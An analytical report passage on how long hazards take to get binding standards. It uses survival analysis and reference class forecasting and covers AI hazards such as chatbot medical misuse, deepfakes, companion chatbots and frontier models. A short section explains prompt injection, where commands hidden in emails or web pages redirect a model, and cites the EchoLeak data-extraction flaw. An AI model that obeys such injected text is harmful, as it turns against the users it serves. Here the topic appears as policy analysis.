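Suppose regulators adopted 4 rules while a group of hazards waited 200 years in total. The yearly rate r is then 4/200, or 0.02. If that rate is constant, the chance of a rule within five years is 1 − exp(−0.1), about 10%, and within twenty years it is about 33%. The average wait is 1/r, or 50 years, and the median is ln(2)/r, or about 35 years. *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology* gives the same formulas for the average and median in cancer patients.

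The 20 hazards in the table led to 16 standards over a combined wait of about 194 years, so r is about 0.08. The formula predicts that 34% of hazards will have a standard within five years and 56% within ten, but the actual shares were 25% and 65%. NIOSH's 53 hazards led to 16 rules over a combined wait of roughly 2,150 years, a rate of 0.007. At that rate, 7% of hazards would have a rule within ten years, but the actual share was 17%.

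The formula misses because neither rate was constant. The rate in the table was about 5% a year for the first five years, 15% for the next five and 6% after that, which fits the idea that a legislature or accreditor needs a few years to act. The rate for the NIOSH documents was far higher in the first decade than afterwards. Medical researchers handle this with a separate rate for each period. *In situ breast cancer surgeries in Sweden*, a cost study, converts published recurrence rates with the same formula and gets a yearly chance of recurrence of 5.5% in the first five years after a mastectomy, 2.6% in the next five and 0.7% after ten.

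### The Kaplan-Meier curve

The Kaplan-Meier method needs no assumption about how the rate changes. It starts with every hazard waiting for a standard and recalculates the share still waiting each time one gets a standard. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) sets out the calculation for cancer studies. The share still waiting after an event is the share before it multiplied by (1 − d/n), where d is the number of events at that moment and n is the number of cases under observation just before. A censored case counts in n until its observation ends, then drops out without changing the share.

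The first event in the table is the alarm goal at 2.6 years, which reduces the number of hazards still waiting from 20 to 19, or 95%. At 4.2 years, one of the remaining 19 gets a standard, so the share still waiting falls to 95% × 18/19, or 90%. It falls to 75% at five years, 45% at 7.2 years, 35% at 9.7 and 25% at 15. The median lag is 7.2 years because that is when the share first drops below half.

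Censoring affects the curve only after that. Five hazards are still waiting after year 15, and observation of three of them, all from ECRI's list, ends at 16.1 years. When Britain banned default passwords at 18.7 years, one of the two remaining hazards got its standard, so the estimated share still waiting halved from 25% to 12.5%. A simple count would put four of the twenty hazards, or 20%, still waiting. One ban should not change the estimate that much. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* suggests cutting such curves off where fewer than five cases remain, which here means at about sixteen years.

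Counting only finished cases understates the lag. For all binding standards in the table, the sixteen finished cases have a median lag of 6.1 years, not far below the Kaplan-Meier median of 7.2. The gap is larger for laws and agency rules alone. The twelve hazards that got one have a median lag of about 6.7 years, but the Kaplan-Meier median for all twenty is 14.6. Epidemiologists meet the same problem during outbreaks, when people with long incubation periods have not yet fallen ill. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average incubation period of COVID-19 in early 2020 was estimated at 3.49 days without a correction and 4.69 days with one.

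### Estimating in two stages

A good estimate combines the chance that a named hazard reaches formal rulemaking with the distribution of times from there to adoption. The chance of a rule by a given year is the chance of reaching rulemaking multiplied by the share of rulemakings that finish in the time left. A single curve for the whole wait is worse because it treats a hazard that nobody in government is working on like one whose rule is nearly finished.

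At least 17 of NIOSH's 53 hazards (32%) reached formal rulemaking, counting the 16 with a rule and heat. GAO timed 58 OSHA standards from the first public notice and found that 36% took five years or less and 72% took ten or less. If OSHA had started work on the day it received each document, the chance of a rule within ten years would be 32% × 72%, or 23%. If it had started five years later, the chance would be 32% × 36%, or 12%. The actual figure, 17%, falls between the two. That agreement is partly luck, because GAO's rules date from 1981 onwards and OSHA worked faster on health rules in the 1970s.

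Heat shows why splitting the process into two stages is useful. In 2020, 48 years after NIOSH's document, no federal rulemaking was under way, and the yearly rate for old NIOSH hazards implied a chance of about 2% over the next five years. OSHA's notice of October 2021 moved heat into the second stage, where the GAO figures imply a 36% chance over five years. Those five years ended in October 2026 without a rule. Of the 37 standards on GAO's list that took more than five years, 21 were finished within ten, which would give heat a 57% chance by October 2031. That is too high, because GAO's list contains only finished rules and the heat rule faces strong political opposition.

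How long the second stage takes also depends heavily on the kind of rule. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* found a median of 401 days from the first notice in the government's agenda to the final rule, for rules from across the government. Only 1.7% took more than ten years, compared with 28% of OSHA's significant standards. Rules that began with an advance notice took over four years on average, according to *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) on the law blog Legal Planet, and expensive ones that also needed a small-business impact analysis took almost five. The post points out that the advance notice may only be a sign that a rule is complicated or disputed.

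The Regulatory Review reports that when Yackee and Yackee controlled for agency budgets, deadlines and other factors, the procedures critics blame for slow rules were associated with faster completion. So in forecasting, an advance notice is better treated as evidence about the type of rule than as a fixed number of extra years.

### Hazards that never get a rule

Some hazards will never get a standard, but the formula 1 − exp(−rT) approaches 100% as T grows. Medical statisticians sometimes handle this with a "cure model", which assumes that a share π of cases will never have the event. The share still waiting at time t is then π + (1 − π)S(t), where S(t) is the survival curve for the rest. A level stretch at the end of a Kaplan-Meier curve seems to give π directly.

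*No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) shows that standard tests can indicate an immune group when none exists. The paper simulated 5,000 cases, all of which would eventually have the event, with a risk that rose and fell in waves. When observation stopped after two to three time units, the curves levelled off at about 55%, and the tests indicated both that an immune group existed and that observation had lasted long enough to measure it. When observation lasted six to seven units, the same tests indicated an immune group of 25%.

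Of the 53 hazards in the NIOSH documents, 44 still had no OSHA rule nine years after their documents, and none of those got one in the next seven years. OSHA later issued rules on seven of the 44, the last on beryllium after 44.6 years, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the seven-year gap that 83% of the hazards would never get a rule. The 70% that still have no rule is therefore an upper limit on the share that will never get one. The share without a rule after twenty years, 79%, is more useful because the data fully determine it.

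Putter and Andersen prefer to ask what happened to the cases instead. They analysed 1,406 leukaemia patients after bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. A cure model suggested that patients over 30 were slightly more often cured, but more of them had died before they could relapse. A technology hazard can also leave the count before the expected rule arrives. The manufacturer may withdraw the product, as the Dalkon Shield's did two years before the device law, or another regulator may act, as the EPA did in 2024 on three chemicals from NIOSH's list. A full estimate would count these outcomes separately from hazards that persist because regulators ignored them.

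### How far the answer moves

Changing the assumptions gives these shares of hazards with a standard:

| Version of the count | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 hazards, any binding standard | 25% | 65% |
| The same, from the last alert, list or disaster before the standard | 50% | 75% |
| The same, from earlier warnings on two hazards | 25% | 55% |
| The 20 hazards, laws and agency rules only | 15% | 45% |
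| ECRI's nine hazards only, any binding standard | 33% | 67% |
| NIOSH's 53 hazards, OSHA rules | 11% | 17% |
| All 73 hazards, any binding standard | 15% | 30% |
| All 73 hazards, laws and agency rules only | 12% | 25% |
| The 62 hazards from NIOSH's and ECRI's lists, any binding standard | 15% | 24% |

The second row measures several of the famous cases from a later event, such as the *Exxon Valdez* spill for oil and the Mirai attacks for passwords. The third row dates surgical fires from the Joint Commission's 2003 alert and painkiller pumps from 2007. Earlier starting points are easy to find. Asbestos, for example, has a lag of under a year in the NIOSH set, but the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898, 74 years before OSHA's rule.

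Other counts start from the invention. *Regulatory lags for new technology*, informal notes from 2013, says that few researchers have compiled such data. A commenter there counts 23 years from the Wright brothers' first flight to the American air commerce law of 1926, and 17 to Britain's first rules. Those figures include years when hardly anyone flew, so they can't be compared with lags measured from a warning.

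Excluding accreditation and contracts lowers the share of hazards with a binding standard within ten years by 20 percentage points, the largest effect of any single definition. Counting state laws would raise the share from 65% to 70% by adding tubing misconnections, which California restricts. California's password law came too late to change the ten-year figure.

Leaving out the famous cases hardly changes the ten-year share, which is almost the same for ECRI's nine hazards as for the whole table. The famous cases are more likely to have any standard at all. Only one of the eleven case histories has none, compared with three of ECRI's nine hazards and 37 of NIOSH's 53.

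The biggest difference is between the two sets. The pooled figure is 30% mostly because NIOSH wrote 53 of the documents, and it would be higher if a hospital safety group had contributed as many. It can serve as a starting point when nothing else is known about a hazard. When a forecaster knows which body would have to act and how many firms would have to comply, the set that more closely resembles the case is a better guide.

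### The usual order, and how often it breaks

None of the 20 hazards has gone through the full textbook sequence of guidance, private requirement and law at national level. Twelve of the 16 standards were laws or agency rules from the start. The other four were private requirements on alarms, CT doses, painkiller pumps and SQL injection, and no national law or rule on those hazards has followed. A private requirement may relieve the pressure for a law, or it may be the only option when legislators are not interested.

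Factory boilers came closest to the textbook order, in which insurers require a safeguard before regulators do. New York's financial regulator, however, required multi-factor login before most insurers did.

Guidance came before a binding standard in at least five of the 16 cases (alarms, surgical fires, pipelines, implants and passwords), but it doesn't help much in predicting when a rule will follow. The Joint Commission's alert on alarms came 11 weeks before its own requirement, while its alert on surgical fires came 13 years before the Medicare rule. A disaster or outbreak occurred between the warning and the standard in at least seven cases.

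### What the method can't fix

With 20 cases, each one changes a share by five percentage points. The 1938 drug law missed the five-year mark by 13 days and counts as within five years only because of rounding. If the 20 hazards were a random sample, the 95% range for the ten-year share would run from about 43% to 82%. For all 73, it would run from about 21% to 41%. More cases would narrow these ranges.

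The ranges and the Kaplan-Meier method both assume that cases are independent, but several are not. OSHA issued four of the NIOSH rules in 1978 under the same director. A single rule in 2006 covered both hexavalent chromium and chromic acid. Six of the table's hazards share an accreditor or regulator with another on the same list, so a change of leadership could affect several at once. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the ranges show.

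Larger studies can separate some overlapping causes. In *Delay on the Path to the Endangered Species List*, Ando (1997) used duration analysis, which includes the Kaplan-Meier method, to test whether interest groups affected how long species waited for legal protection. The same approach could test whether a disaster, a deadline or a private requirement speeds up a standard, but sixteen standards are too few to test even two of these causes at once.

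Counting forward from hazard lists deals with the bias towards famous cases, but it doesn't account for warnings that were wrong. In Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the sociologist Allan Mazur went back a generation later to 31 public controversies about health risks from 1948 to 1971 to see whether each warning had been right. Warnings from scientists working in conventional ways at established institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen groups.

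Mazur's question matters here because a false alarm should not lead to a rule, but in a base rate it looks the same as a real hazard that regulators neglected. It is hard to say how common false alarms are. The European Environment Agency asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary but received no suitable ones, so it reviewed the subject separately in its second volume. The warnings from NIOSH and ECRI are probably mostly sound because both are expert bodies, though several of the NIOSH hazards were minor.

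Britain's password ban is the only foreign standard among the 32 in the two sets, and no calculation can make up for the lack of others. Coad, Biggi and Giuliani (2021), in *Asbestos, leaded petrol, and other aberrations*, compared when countries banned asbestos, leaded petrol, DDT, plastic bags and smoking in public places, and when they made drivers wear seatbelts. Richer countries were often no quicker, and a country that was early with one ban was not much more likely to be early with another. An American lag therefore can't be adjusted to fit another country based on its reputation for fast or slow regulation.

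## AI hazards named so far and the rules that followed

Most warnings about today's AI products are less than five years old, so a hazard that still lacks a binding standard has not lacked one for long. Five hazards have enough dated warnings and laws to compare: medical misuse of chatbots, hostile instructions hidden in a model's input, sexual deepfakes, harm to minors from companion chatbots, and severe risks from the most capable models. For four of the five, legislators somewhere adopted a binding standard covering at least part of the hazard within two and a half years of an early prominent warning. Most of those standards came from American states or from abroad. The US Congress has legislated on only one of the five, sexual deepfakes, and did so more than seven years after a journalist described them.

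### Medical misuse of chatbots

ECRI ranked misuse of AI chatbots first on its 2026 list of health technology hazards, dated 21 January in Healthcare Innovation's *Chatbot Misuse Tops ECRI’s Health Technology Hazard List* (2026). ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* covers general products such as ChatGPT, which no regulator treats as a medical device. ECRI deliberately left out chatbots built for medicine, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. More than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information, by OpenAI's count. In ECRI's tests, one chatbot wrongly approved placing an electrode for electrical surgery over a patient's shoulder blade, which could have caused burns.

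January 2026 is a late date to count from, because WHO (2023) had already called for caution with language models in health on 16 May 2023. WHO published detailed guidance in January 2024. ECRI also ranked AI in healthcare first in its 2025 list (*Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list*), though that entry covered every kind of AI tool.

Accreditors have so far offered hospitals advice and optional certificates. On 17 September 2025, according to the National Law Review, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It advises hospitals to put someone in charge of AI tools, tell patients when AI directly affects their care, keep testing tools after installation, and report errors confidentially to an outside body. The two organisations wanted the reporting to be voluntary because they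 feared regulation could stifle innovation. Their guidance came four months before ECRI's 2026 list, so that list can't have prompted it.

The Joint Commission (2026) launched a certificate in responsible AI use on 1 June. The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, not the quality of any product, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first network to earn one. Hospitals can keep their accreditation without the certificate, so it is not a binding standard.

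Two other accreditors have started voluntary programmes. URAC gave its first healthcare AI accreditations to three companies in August (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). The American College of Radiology opened a programme for radiology facilities in December, with ten pilot sites due in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). Evidence of harm is still thin. ECRI (2026) extended its problem-reporting network to AI errors only on 25 August, and asked for more data.

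State legislatures moved sooner. On 28 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), which took effect on 1 January 2025. Clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their care must say so and explain how to reach a human. Newsom signed the law 16 months after the WHO's warning and 16 months before ECRI's 2026 list. But it covers messages that a clinic sends, while ECRI was mainly worried about patients and staff asking a general chatbot their own questions.

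Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* bars AI from providing therapy. Representative Bob Morgan introduced the bill on 28 January 2025, and it became law on 1 August. Nevada passed a similar law that year, and Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists five more states that have followed since. These states already licensed therapists, so they could extend an existing system instead of building a new one.

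Outside mental health, lawmakers have passed much less. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) found that several states considered wider bans on chatbots posing as licensed health professionals, but by mid-2026 none had enacted one that year. Holland & Knight (2026) reported in May that Congress had passed no significant law on AI in healthcare. The FDA was still collecting advice on generative AI in medical devices in October, when the American Hospital Association sent its recommendations (*AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026).

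Most state bills fail too. States enacted 34 of more than 250 health AI bills in 2025, according to Mondaq, and 33 of more than 280 in roughly the first half of 2026, according to Manatt Health. That is about one in eight, and many of those dealt with other problems, such as health insurers using AI to deny claims.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text. An attacker can therefore hide a command in a web page or an email, and a model that reads it may follow that command instead of the user's. Researchers demonstrated the weakness in September 2022, and that month the programmer Simon Willison named it "prompt injection", after SQL injection.

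OWASP put prompt injection first on its Top 10 for language model applications in August 2023. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned developers about it the same month. In June 2025 researchers published details of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's AI assistant that let an attacker extract company data by sending an email, without the recipient clicking on anything.

Card companies wrote OWASP's earlier list for websites into their contracts within 23 months. Forty months after OWASP published its language model list, no buyer or private body with comparable reach appears to have made it a requirement. One likely reason is that programmers knew how to prevent SQL injection. The National Cyber Security Centre explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a database can keep commands apart from data, but a language model has no such internal boundary,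 so developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. A standard could not simply require a known fix, but it could limit the damage, for example by restricting what a model may do after reading an outsider's text.

The closest thing to a law on prompt injection is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024. It requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to guard against inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't mention prompt injection by name but probably covers some of it. The EU has postponed this requirement to December 2027 at the earliest. By a strict count, prompt injection has gone more than four years since it was named without a binding rule. If Article 15 counts, the lag is 21 months to adoption and more than five years until anyone has to comply.

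### Sexual deepfakes

In December 2017 Samantha Cole, a journalist at the technology site Motherboard, reported that an anonymous Reddit user was putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos with machine-learning software. In March 2019 Virginia extended its law on non-consensual sexual images to cover fakes, effective that July. South Korea made it a crime to create or distribute such fakes in March 2020.

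Those laws came well before the best-known American guidance, the FBI's public warning in June 2023 about criminals who used altered images for extortion. By then the technology had become much cheaper. In late 2023, boys at schools in Texas and New Jersey circulated fake nude images of girls in their classes, and in January 2024 fakes of Taylor Swift drew tens of millions of views on X.

Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, eleven months after it was introduced. Anyone who knowingly publishes intimate images of an adult without consent, whether real or generated, can go to prison for up to two years. The maximum is three years if the images are of a minor. Those penalties applied at once. Websites and apps had until 19 May 2026 to set up a system to remove such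 images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can now penalise those that don't.

The federal law came 7.4 years after Cole's article and about 16 months after the Swift images. The fakes that spread among schoolchildren resemble the trigger events behind older laws, and the victims' families lobbied for the bill. The bill also had an easier path because almost nobody defends the conduct and Congress could extend an existing kind of offence. Some civil liberties groups objected that a 48-hour deadline would push sites into deleting lawful images without checking, but they persuaded very few legislators.

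### Companion chatbots and minors

Companion chatbots play a friend, partner or fictional character over many conversations. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the American maker of Replika, one such product, to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited the risks to minors and the lack of any age check. The order was binding, but it applied to only one company and rested on general privacy law.

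In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, advised in April 2025 that nobody under 18 should use companion chatbots. A few days later New York adopted the first state law on companion chatbots as part of its budget. Since 5 November 2025, the law has required operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users that they are not talking to a person.

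California's law, which Governor Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, has more specific protection for minors. When operators know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the companion is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep the companion from producing sexually explicit images. They also need a protocol that stops the chatbot encouraging self-harm and refers users at risk to a crisis service, according to JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules*. People injured by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, less than a year after Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill.

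Other states followed quickly. In 2026, eleven had enacted a total of twelve chatbot laws by midyear, according to Manatt Health, and ten of those laws require operators to detect and respond to talk of suicide or self-harm. Most had yet to take effect. Washington, Oregon and Colorado set a start date of 1 January 2027, and Georgia, Idaho and Iowa set theirs for July 2027. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) warns companies that such laws can expose them to statutory damages and class actions.

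Prosecutors can also use older laws in the meantime. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies under its Medical Practice Act, alleging that a chatbot had presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist with an invented licence number. By mid-2026 no court had ruled that the company broke the law. OSHA similarly uses employers' general duty against heat, and in both cases the government has to prove that a broad law fits the facts.

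### Severe risks from frontier models

In May 2023 a group led by Google DeepMind's Toby Shevlane described how frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. Days later, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That July, seven companies agreed to voluntary safety commitments with the White House.

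The EU already had a bill when the 2023 warnings came. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most legislators had heard of general-purpose models. Negotiators added duties for these models later, mostly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The EU adopted the law on 13 June 2024, about a year after the warnings and three years after the proposal.

Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must document them and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

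In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to delay its rules for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards were not ready. The same problem had delayed its security rules for wireless devices. Orrick reported a political agreement in May. According to Liu, the amended text moves the start date for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The start date for general-purpose models did not change.

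Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first frontier model bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. Exactly a year later he signed a lighter one. Since 1 January 2026 the largest developers have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's version in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

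An earlier federal requirement did not last. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports routine, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

### Binding and voluntary federal action in 2026

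On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. Manatt Health describes a voluntary framework under which the government can examine highly advanced models before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), developers can give access up to 30 days before release, and the order rules out any licensing requirement.

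Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

The action against Anthropic was binding, but it was an order to one company about two products, much like the FDA's action on the Therac-25. It set no general requirement for other developers to follow, so this report does not count it as a binding standard. It may still have changed developers' behaviour, because after June every American developer had reason to think the government could block its products.

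The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Observers can use the deadlines to check which companies keep their promises, but no company has agreed to a penalty for missing them.

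US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill on 4 June that would require developers to plan for catastrophic risks, with outside auditors checking that they follow the plans. It would also override state laws on how companies develop AI models, which could remove some existing duties.

The federal government has helped undo one state law. Colorado adopted broad duties on AI discrimination in 2024 and later postponed them to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued, the Justice Department supported the suit, and a federal court suspended enforcement. In May the legislature replaced the law with a much narrower one that dropped developers' duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Judged by adoption date, Colorado was among the fastest regulators of AI discrimination in the country, but its original duties never applied to anyone.

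### What 684 federal documents contain

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency papers. For each of 24 risks, the paper recorded whether a document mentioned the risk and whether it described specific measures in detail.

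| Risk category | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses, including prompt injection | 332 | 73 (22%) |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 (33%) |
| Overreliance and unsafe use, including emotional dependence | 82 | 24 (29%) |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 9 | 1 (11%) |

For every risk, at most 45% of the documents that mentioned it covered it in detail. Healthcare and finance had the widest gaps between how vulnerable 272 surveyed experts thought they were and how fully the documents covered them.

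These figures measure attention, because the collection mixes proposals with enacted laws and leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. A language model classified the documents, after the researchers compared several models with human reviewers on only six documents. The counts are good enough to show that federal documents mention AI security far more often than they specify what to do about it, but small differences between categories mean little.

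Hung and colleagues also warn that enacted measures took up to 664 days to become law after being proposed. The 664-day example is a weather-research fellowship programme that lists AI as a possible topic. Their other two examples, at 445 and 435 days, concern training for government purchasing staff and efforts against human trafficking. None of the three is an AI safety rule, so the figures are poor evidence of how long such rules take. The figures also leave out failed bills and the time between a warning and a bill.

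### Insurers: more exclusions than conditions

American insurers have mostly responded to AI by refusing to cover it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, issued optional clauses that insurers can use from January 2026 to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals.

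An exclusion gives customers no guidance on how to use AI safely. It may discourage some firms from using AI at all, but a firm that tests its chatbot carefully loses the same cover as one that doesn't. Unsettled liability probably adds to insurers' caution. Manatt Health counted about 20 state bills in 2026 on who should pay for harm from AI tools, and none had passed by the middle of the year.

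A few insurers attach conditions to AI cover. Munich Re has insured AI systems against performing worse than promised since 2018, and examines each system first. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up launched in 2025, has published its own standard for AI agents, which includes tests for prompt injection, and sells insurance alongside certification. These are still small specialist products. No requirement is yet as common in AI insurance as multi-factor login was in cyber insurance in 2021, when nearly every insurer demanded it.

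### The dates side by side

The table gives the earliest binding standard found in any country or American state. "Frontier models" stands for severe risks from them.

| Hazard | Named | First guidance | First binding standard | In effect | Lag in years | US federal standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical misuse of chatbots | May 2023 | Jan 2024 | California, Sept 2024 (clinics' messages only) | Jan 2025 | 1.4 | None |
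| Prompt injection | Sept 2022 | Aug 2023 | None of its own | – | 4.2+ | None |
| Sexual deepfakes | Dec 2017 | June 2023 | Virginia, March 2019 | July 2019 | 1.3 | May 2025 |
| Companion chatbots | Feb 2023 | April 2025 | New York, May 2025 | Nov 2025 | 2.3 | None |
| Frontier models | May 2023 | July 2023 | EU, June 2024 | Aug 2025 | 1.1 | None |

For the older hazards, the pooled table includes only nationwide standards. On that basis, the lag is 2.3 years for sexual deepfakes, measured to South Korea's law, and stays at 1.1 years for frontier models. It is 2.6 years for companion chatbots, because Australia's online safety regulator registered binding industry codes covering them in September 2025. Medical misuse becomes a censored case, like prompt injection, meaning that no qualifying standard exists yet. Three of the five AI hazards therefore had a national or EU-wide standard within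 three years, compared with one of the 20 older hazards.

Part of that difference comes from the method. The AI lags are measured to the first law anywhere in the world, which nearly always comes before the first American one, while the older cases are almost entirely American. Only one of the five AI hazards has a US federal standard, which took 7.4 years. The five are also famous cases, so they are weak evidence about the many AI hazards that have drawn no legislation.

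The starting dates are debatable as well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* set out the dangers of very capable AI in 2014, and counting from then would change the shortest lag in the table to ten years. Counting medical misuse from ECRI's 2026 list would make its lag negative, because the rule came before the list.

The order of events differs from the textbook sequence. No accreditor, insurer or large buyer acted before a legislature on any of the five AI hazards, although private bodies supplied the only standards on several of the older hazards. Guidance clearly preceded the law in two cases, preceded it by a few days in a third, and followed it by four years in a fourth. The deepfake and companion chatbot laws drew heavily on cases of harm to identifiable people, whereas the EU's and California's frontier rules addressed a danger that was still mostly a forecast. Four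 of the five hazards have a law, and among the earliest laws on each, the EU's frontier rules took the longest to take effect after adoption, at almost 14 months.

*Quantifying the Governance Lag* (Wedd, 2026), one small attempt to put such lags on a single scale, proposes an index that adds the time from first documentation to guidance, from guidance to enactment, and from enactment to enforcement. The middle dates cancel out, so the index is the time from documentation to enforcement. Wedd calls it a proposal that still needs validation, and several of its dates do not fit its own definitions. For example, the Three Mile Island row puts enactment three months before documentation. The paper concludes that the lag for AI, at more than 40 months for prompt injection, significantly exceeds those in other industries, but two of its four comparison cases took about seven years. The other two,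 Three Mile Island and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, were much shorter, but they start from an accident and end with an order about particular machines, while the AI case starts from a research paper and would end only with a general law.

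## Using the record to forecast binding AI rules

Forecasters can estimate when an AI hazard will get a binding standard in two ways. The first is to study the hazard itself, including how much harm it does, which bills mention it and who opposes them. The second, called reference class forecasting, is to ask how often and how fast earlier hazards got a binding standard, then adjust for whatever is special about this case.

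### The method

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky distinguished singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about the outcomes of similar cases. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it. One result is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. A building, for example, is finished on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or unusual storms. Each is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial.

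Kahneman and Tversky's correction has five steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds its average, makes an intuitive estimate, judges how well such estimates predict outcomes, and then moves the estimate towards the average. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books sell 4,000 on average. The publisher believes that, given two manuscripts, he could pick the better seller 80% of the time. That gives a predictability of 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6, and a corrected forecast of 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. They warned that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure.

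In 2004 the British government put the idea to use by requiring forecasts for large transport projects to allow for past overruns. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reported that rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast on average, and that forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years. He also retells a story from Kahneman, whose team was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

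Both works describe limits to the method. Flyvbjerg writes that it may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent, and that a good reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Both warnings apply to AI. In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advised looking at more than one class when several seem to fit, and thinking harder if they disagree.

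### Three starting points for one hazard

Suppose an AI hazard first appears on a list in December 2026, and nobody has proposed a rule on it. The end of 2028 is then two years away, and the end of 2031 is five years away.

Of the 73 older hazards in the pooled estimate, which are the broadest class, only asbestos and vinyl chloride had a binding standard within two years, and 11 had one within five. Excluding standards imposed through accreditation or contracts lowers the five-year count to nine, all covered by US federal laws or rules.

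For hazards already in rulemaking, the best reference class is GAO's 58 OSHA standards. OSHA finished 10 of them within three years of its first public notice and 21 within five. Those shares are too high to apply to a new rulemaking, because GAO's list leaves out every rule that OSHA abandoned. The equivalent stage in Congress is a bill. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict which bills will pass, uses a historical US rate of 14 bills enacted out of 558, or 2.5%. At that rate, twenty bills on one hazard would have a 40% chance of producing at least one law if their outcomes were independent, but they rarely are, since the same committee can block all twenty.

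The third class is hazards that have just caused a disaster. Ten disasters from the case histories could have led to a US federal standard: the elixir deaths, thalidomide, the vinyl chloride cancers, Bhopal, *Exxon Valdez*, Phillips, Imperial Sugar, Mirai, Colonial Pipeline and Deepwater Horizon. A federal standard aimed at the hazard followed within two years in six cases and within five years in seven. The accident prevention standard after Bhopal took longer, and there is still no general federal rule on dust explosions (Imperial Sugar) or default passwords (Mirai). California's password law came just over two years after Mirai, which raises the five-year count to eight if state laws are included.

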